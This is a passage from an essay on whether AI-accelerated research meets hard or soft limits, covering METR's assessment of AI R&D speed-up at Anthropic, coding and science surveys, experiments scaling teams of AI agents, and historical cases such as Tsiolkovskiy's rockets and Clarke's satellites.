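Someone who only wants to know whether a statement is true can rely on Lean and a check of the wording, but someone who wants to use the ideas elsewhere has to understand them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use yet for any of the 372 results. He has no doubt that mathematicians would find some if they understood the new ideas in all of them, and adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI. The difficulty of reading the papers looks like a soft limit, because more thinking could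 produce clearer proofs, but the number of hours people have for reading is harder to change.

### More code, but not as many more programs

Programmers do nearly all their work on a computer, but what they make still has to reach users. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

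Amdahl's law gives one way to interpret those numbers. If coding became 2.8 times faster, releases came out 1.3 times as often and nothing else changed, then coding was about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest would be deciding what to build, then testing, reviewing and delivering it to users. That seems plausible, though the calculation uses the top of the range for the coding speedup.

There are other explanations. Programmers may be putting more into each release, or AI may write longer code to do the same job, in which case some of the extra activity isn't extra work. Companies may also need a few years to reorganise around faster coding. The download figure raises a different worry, that faster releases won't help much if people don't want more software. This is less of a problem for science, where one good result can be useful even if few people read it.

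### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research also happens on computers, but it needs a lot of them. The closest outside look at it is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. A small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

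Anthropic combines its models' test scores into a single index. METR found that since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous nineteen months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

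METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training doesn't explain the change. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The test scores also come mainly from tasks with clear answers, so they may overstate improvement on the vaguer tasks that make up much of research.

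Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a rival explanation. He is concerned with the computing that researchers use for experiments, not for training the final model. He borrows a formula in which

progress in software = constant × labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

If AI doubles research labour and the company also doubles its computing for experiments, progress doubles. Doubling the labour alone would multiply progress by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and that 46% gain is less than half of the increase from doubling both. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers can do more has good reason to buy them more computing, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

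His disagreement with METR is partly about what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was also an indirect cause of the acceleration that came from those chips. His point still matters for the question of limits, because research labour and computing rose together. Anthropic's acceleration therefore doesn't show what would happen if thinking became abundant and the number of chips stayed fixed. His formula assumes that labour can always make up for missing experiments, which is what economists dispute when they argue about ρ.

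The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts more weight on METR's finding that no observed bottleneck or strong diminishing return would prevent further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that bottlenecks could still appear. METR's finding is evidence against a bottleneck that already severely limits progress, but it is weaker evidence about later bottlenecks, which may be hard to see until the steps before them speed up.

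By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work in October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its own index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

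Both statements could be true. AI may have helped more by late November than in the period the report covered. Or new ideas may have been getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found in many other fields, and AI may have kept progress on its old trend when it would otherwise have slowed. So a steady index doesn't prove that AI made no difference. But it's better evidence than a remark in an interview, and it suggests that having AI write most of the code doesn't speed up research much while people still have to guide nearly every change.

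### Seven hours a week in the laboratory

In September 2026 Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a survey of 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. Nearly half of them said they used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

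The scientists estimated the time saved themselves, and such estimates can be badly wrong. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may not have become better at judging how much time they save.

The backlog may have grown because scientists are producing hypotheses faster than they can test them, as one would expect if experiments had become the bottleneck. But a backlog also grows when a laboratory loses staff or funding, as many American ones did in 2025. A longer list can help, because a laboratory that can test only ten ideas a year will do better picking them from a thousand than from twenty, provided it can tell which are good.

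Choosing which ideas to test is hard, and people still do much of it. AI agents in Google's Co-Scientist debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, but experts decided which ones to test in the laboratory. More reasoning may also bring diminishing returns when no new data arrive. DeBardeleben describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues, who let a system link scientific concepts for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, the new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point, although it kept finding new connections among them. This was only one system, and a new starting point might have helped it as much as a new measurement.

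In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do hands-on scientific work in laboratories or in the field, mostly at their workplaces, in subjects from nuclear fusion to primate behaviour. At least five used AI every day, but the interviewees saw three barriers to using it in hands-on work. A mistake could ruin months of preparation, AI tools were hard to use in places such as clean rooms and forests, and some skills depended on knowledge that nobody had written down. For instance, a scientist who makes fuel capsules for fusion experiments handles them partly by feel.

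Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these barriers are, and most interviewees had chatbots in mind, not robots. Robot arms can already do some routine laboratory work, but Hou and colleagues describe them as expensive and inflexible, so most university laboratories still do these tasks by hand. Better machines could change all of this, but some interviewees didn't want much change and preferred tools that would keep records or warn them of mistakes to tools that would do the science for them.

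### Why did mathematics speed up first?

As proofs and hypotheses became easier to produce, mathematicians began to run short of time to read the proofs, and scientists of experiments to test the hypotheses. This supports the view that bottlenecks move, and the order is roughly what MacAskill and Moorhouse and Benjamin Jones had predicted.

Physical bottlenecks may explain that order, but so may the way AI models are trained. A computer can check a proof or run a program automatically, so AI companies can train models on millions of such problems and correct every mistake. They can't do that as easily with hypotheses about cells. Models may therefore be better at mathematics than at biology, and laboratories might speed up a good deal once the models improve, even with the same equipment. The growing backlogs support the physical explanation only if the untested hypotheses are worth testing,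 and the survey figures don't show whether they are.

The new bottlenecks also consist partly of thinking, such as reviewing code, explaining a proof and choosing which of a thousand hypotheses to test, so more thinking might move them again. It won't speed up every step, because a cell culture, for example, takes time to grow however much thinking is applied, though somebody might design an experiment that doesn't need the culture.

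The increase in labour has also been small compared with the projected increases. A scientist who used to need 40 hours for a week's work and now needs 33 can do about 1.2 times as much. In August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents for every day a person worked. If an agent did as much work in a day as a person, total labour would be about four times what it was without agents. The conservative projection is ten million times within a decade of parity. Forecasting bots caught up with a team of professionals in about a year, so a small total can still be growing fast, but nobody has yet seen how a thousandfold increase in labour affects a laboratory.

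Above all, most of the new thinking has gone into using existing tools. Much of the argument against lasting bottlenecks is that a larger workforce would rebuild the tools, and rebuilding them takes longer than two years. Two years into the Human Genome Project, its scientists would probably have said that reading DNA was the bottleneck and that better analysis hardly helped, which would have been true only of the machines they had then.

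## What evidence would show that a limit is real?

An accurate measurement of today's bottleneck doesn't show how long it will last. Some claims about limits do cover tools and methods that don't exist yet, and four questions help to pick them out:

1. Which goal does the limit block?
2. Does the argument cover every route to that goal, or only one?
3. Which of its assumptions could someone change?
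4. How far is present practice from the bound?

An old calculation about balloons shows why all four matter. In *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines*, the Russian schoolteacher Tsiolkovskiy (1903), who wanted to send instruments above the atmosphere, calculated that a small balloon carrying one kilogram to 27 kilometres would need an envelope weighing 10 grams per square metre. That is a fifth as much as cigarette paper, and he thought anything so thin would tear and leak. In 2013 Japanese researchers flew a large balloon made of plastic film weighing less than 3 grams per square metre, and it reached nearly 54 kilometres. So better materials could overcome the limit he saw. But a balloon rises only while it weighs less than the air it displaces, so no balloon can leave the atmosphere, whatever it is made of. That limit is hard, but it applies only to balloons, and Tsiolkovskiy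 went on to propose rockets.

The fourth question matters because a real limit may be unrelated to the present difficulty. In 1903 balloons had reached only 22 kilometres, and better materials could still take them more than twice as high.

### Which evidence counts for more?

Evidence for a limit is generally stronger when it rules out more of the approaches nobody has tried. By that standard, the best evidence is a derivation from a well-tested law that applies to every approach. Conservation of energy, for example, rules out even perpetual motion machines that nobody has designed yet. An experiment in which the law failed would overturn such a limit, but much more often someone finds an approach the derivation didn't cover. Fuel cells avoid Carnot's limit this way, because it applies only to heat engines.

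The next strongest evidence, after a law of physics, is a mathematical proof that a task needs some minimum amount of data or computation. The proof ranks lower, even though a law of physics could turn out to be false, because a proof is certain only about the problem as stated, and somebody still has to show that the real task matches that problem.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that some computations consist largely of steps that must be done in order, so extra processors can't shorten them much. In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest built a puzzle that required starting with 2 and squaring it about 80 trillion times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the same very large number. He expected it to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary computer. As far as anyone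 knows, he couldn't have skipped a squaring, but each one took much less time than Rivest had allowed. Rivest could get the answer quickly because he knew the prime factors of the large number. A limit of this kind holds only if the real task meets its assumptions, which here include that the solver doesn't know the factors.

A measured plateau is weaker evidence of a limit. Someone increases the labour on a problem, keeps everything else fixed, and finds that progress stops rising. The result applies only to the tools and workers tested, and a test with better ones could overturn it. But it measures the effect of adding labour, which experts usually have to guess.

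When experts judge that a limit is real, they can rule out only the approaches they can think of. Their judgement deserves more weight if they can identify a step where every known approach fails, and less if their main reason is that many people have tried without success. A single working counterexample refutes the judgement, and a poor record on similar claims should lower confidence in it.

Past failure is the weakest evidence for a limit, because it covers only what people have already tried. In the earlier model of unknown difficulty, even an enormous failed effort may barely raise the probability we should assign to a hard limit. One success would overturn this evidence, and it is much weaker if all the attempts shared a fixable flaw.

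A proof is usually stronger evidence of a limit than a measurement, but there are exceptions. Physicists trusted von Neumann's faulty proof against hidden variables in quantum mechanics for about thirty years, and a careful measurement would have been better evidence.

### Adding agents until they stop helping

Measured plateaus are rare because nobody can hire a thousand times as many biologists to test for one. AI agents make such a test possible. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of them the same well-defined research problem for the same length of time, to find the point where extra agents mostly repeat one another's work or get in the way. The experimenters would then improve the agents' coordination tools and measure how far that point moves.

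The problem he suggests is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

If a hundred agents achieve only slightly more than fifty do, they may be duplicating work, or the easy improvements may have run out. Suppose one agent cuts the training time by 10% in a day, and ten agents cut it by 20%. To distinguish the two explanations, the experimenters could give one agent ten days from the same starting point, which is the same total amount of work. If it cuts the time by 40%, more improvements were available, and the ten agents found fewer of them because they worked at the same time. If it also stops at 20%, the problem has probably become harder. Trammell has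 also suggested checking whether past improvements depend on one another. Improvements that work separately could have been found at the same time, while those that help only in combination probably had to be found in order.

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to Trammell's. They had up to 100 copies of one AI model work for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up software for graphics chips or writing proofs that a computer can check. When the agents worked alone and only the best result counted, 50 agents achieved at least 81% of the improvement that 100 did. A single team that shared notes did worse with 100 members than with 64 on all four tasks where the researchers tried it. But ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 on those tasks by 8% to 30%, so the large team's decline was due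 to how the agents were organised rather than how many there were.

On one task, a single agent averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. In six hours, two agents that shared notes scored 5.4 points higher than one. The lone agent had got stuck while easy gains remained.

In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether an agent is stuck or the problem is hard. They took agents that had stopped improving on a programming contest problem and gave each 30 more attempts. Groups that kept their memories improved by 1.4% to 1.9%. Groups that started afresh, knowing only the best solution so far, improved by 4.5% to 9.2% and usually cost about half as much. Both started from the same solution, so the difference can't be due to the problem getting harder. Further restarts brought smaller average gains each time (11.2%, 4.8% and then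 1.7%), probably because the problem was getting harder. In another experiment, with only three runs of each version, agents tried to improve the training of a small language model. Four working separately did no better than one with the same total budget, though a team that restarted did about 2% better.

Agents' progress on the speedrun can also be compared with people's. From interviews with two prolific contributors and an AI system's reading of the records, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, and that the effort behind each record has stayed fairly steady since January 2025. If agents stall at a point where people kept improving with steady effort, the agents are probably the problem. METR started six long agent runs from a March 2026 record and found that, at best, they matched what people would have achieved for the same money only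 up to about $3,000. However, its estimate of human effort is very rough.

Luck can also make large groups look better than they are. Training times vary slightly from run to run, even for the same program. The fastest of ten timings will be about 1.5 standard deviations faster than average, and the fastest of a thousand about 3.2. Experimenters therefore have to time the winning program again. When METR did so, all the apparent progress by two older models disappeared.

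Wang and colleagues also varied more than labour, because each added agent brought its own workspace for running tests. Experimenters would have to make a larger group share the same chips to learn what extra thinking can do with fixed equipment. Sharing chips could make a large difference, since running experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's runs.

The choice of formula can also hide a plateau. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a curve to the results of one to eight AI research agents working for up to 72 hours. Under the formula, scores approach 100% as the number of agents grows, even in a short time. It may predict well within the tested range, but it couldn't reveal a ceiling on scores or a minimum time the work requires, even if one existed.

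Even a clean plateau would show only a soft limit, because it would apply to particular agents with particular tools. In about 10,000 speedrun runs recorded by the company Prime Intellect, agents were very good at tuning and combining known methods, but they had few new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. A better model might get past the point where they stopped. If the plateau persisted through many changes of model, team and tools, a hard limit would become more likely, but showing that the limit is hard would still require an argument that covers the changes nobody has tried.

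### A route on paper

A claim that no route exists covers every possible design, so one workable design refutes it. The engineer Eric Drexler calls the search for such designs exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics what people could build with tools they don't yet have. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes a passage in which he describes it as a way to study part of what future technology could do. A workable design shows that at least that much is possible, and later inventors may do better.

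Tsiolkovskiy's rocket is the classic example. After balloons he considered cannons, and calculated that firing instruments 300 kilometres up from a barrel as tall as the Eiffel Tower would make them weigh about 1,000 times as much as usual during the shot. A rocket can accelerate gently. If it throws out gas at speed v, and R is its mass before burning the fuel divided by its mass afterwards, its final speed in empty space, ignoring gravity, is

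V = v × ln R

This equation sets no maximum speed, but the fuel needed grows very quickly as the speed rises. To reach 10 kilometres a second, roughly what getting into orbit takes, R has to be about 148 if the gas leaves at 2 kilometres a second. Tsiolkovskiy proposed burning hydrogen in oxygen, which has a theoretical gas speed of 5.2 kilometres a second and lowers R to about 7. A rocket first reached space 41 years after his article, which contributed little because hardly anyone outside Russia had read it.

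In *Extra-Terrestrial Relays*, the science writer Arthur C. Clarke (1945) pointed out that a satellite orbiting above the equator, 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre, would circle once a day and so stay over the same spot. Three of them could relay radio and television to nearly the whole world. He admitted that nobody had direct evidence that radio waves could pass between the ground and space, and suggested testing this by bouncing some off the Moon. American army engineers did so three months later. According to UN News (2008), Syncom 3 became the first satellite to fulfil his prediction, in 1964.

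Clarke was less reliable about the details than about the central idea. He imagined stations with living quarters for a crew, and thought atomic rockets were probably less than twenty years away. Engineers tested nuclear rocket engines on the ground in the 1960s, but none has yet carried anything into orbit.

These are famous successes, and nobody has a list of the designs that looked just as sound but failed. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) uses both examples and states that they were selected. Some designs also remain untested for decades. Drexler argued in detail in 1992 that machines could build objects atom by atom, and has compared the idea with early work on spaceflight in an article for the Oxford Martin School. The chemist Richard Smalley thought basic physical principles ruled out such machines, and nobody has settled the dispute by building one.

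A design is also weak evidence of when a machine will be built. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson accepts that physics allows Drexler's machines but sees no reason to expect them to arrive suddenly. He guessed in 2013 that people had come 10–30% of the way in 27 years, which at a steady pace leaves between about 60 and 240 years. One reader replied that this estimate assumes human minds do the work.

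Epoch AI's proposal of July 2026 is meant to fill that gap. Researchers would define a technology precisely, state what they assume about AI (how many systems there are, how fast they work and what machines they can operate), and estimate how long development would take. Epoch AI knows of only one public study like this, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build. He found that it could double in size in weeks.

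To address the worry that nobody can model a superintelligence, Epoch AI starts with weaker systems. If a billion AI systems as good as human experts could build a technology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the weaker systems failed, the smarter ones might still succeed, so such a study could refute a claimed limit but not establish one. To be useful here, it would also have to list the steps that must happen one after another and the shortest possible time for each, because any minimum total time would come from those steps.

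### Five claimed limits

| Claimed limit | Goal it blocks | Routes it covers | What could change | Distance from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planck-energy collider | Seeing collisions at the Planck energy | Colliders, but not indirect tests such as proton decay | Magnets, type of particle, energy supply | Today's largest collider falls short by a factor of about 10^15 |
| Cosmic variance | Knowing the average strength of the sky's broadest patterns | Every analysis of a map of our own sky | The viewpoint, if light from distant clusters reveals other skies | Already reached for the broadest patterns |
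| Two-week weather horizon | Forecasting particular weather beyond two weeks | Every forecast from measured conditions, if Lorenz was right | The theory of how small errors spread | Good models manage nine or ten days |
| Ten-year drug harm | Knowing what ten years of use will do | Watching patients, but not prediction from other evidence | Whether early signs predict the harm | A ten-year trial can't be shorter, but no bound on prediction is known |
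| Parallel research | Making more progress in a fixed time | Present agents with present tools | Models, team structure, equipment | Some groups have already stopped improving, but no final bound is known |

Of the five limits, cosmic variance has the best evidence, partly because the goal it limits is so narrow. The collider limit covers only one route, but the remaining distance is so great that anyone forecasting scientific progress this century can safely ignore that route. A series of real weather forecasts, issued in advance, that stayed useful for a month would overturn the two-week figure. The drug limit depends on the drug, so it makes little sense to claim or deny it for medicine as a whole.

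### Who has to prove it?

Sceptics and optimists both need evidence for their confidence, but when a decision depends on the answer, the harm each mistake would do matters too. Suppose a drug regulator could spend $100 million preparing for a surge of new medicines, and would lose $2 billion if the surge came and it wasn't ready. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a surge is above 5%. Now suppose a company could save $50 million by cancelling a long safety trial, in the hope that computer models will soon predict the harm the trial would detect, but would lose $1 billion if they didn't. It should cancel only if it is more than 95% sure that the models will work. Someone who gives both events a 27% chance should tell the regulator to prepare and the company to keep its trial. Courts similarly require more certainty to imprison someone than to award damages.

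But high stakes are not evidence that a limit will be overcome. The regulator can prepare for a flood while thinking it unlikely. People also can't win every argument by naming a large enough disaster, because they need evidence for the size of the loss, and preparing for everything would cost too much.

Disagreement about bottlenecks can lead people who want similar things to support opposite policies. On 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra says that people who want faster AI development often expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to arrive, and would like to cut that to 35. Those who fear a catastrophe, she says, often expect upheaval within a few years or less, and would like it to take perhaps ten.

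Waiting for better evidence is sometimes the best choice, but it leaves less time to prepare. Cotra thinks the clearest sign of acceleration would be researchers inside AI companies making discoveries faster, but she says it would come very late. Test scores come earlier but are easier to dismiss as unrealistic. She suggests measuring output where AI has been adopted most, for example whether a solar panel factory makes panels faster. A regulator that needs five years to prepare may have to act on such evidence before anyone knows whether the limit is hard.
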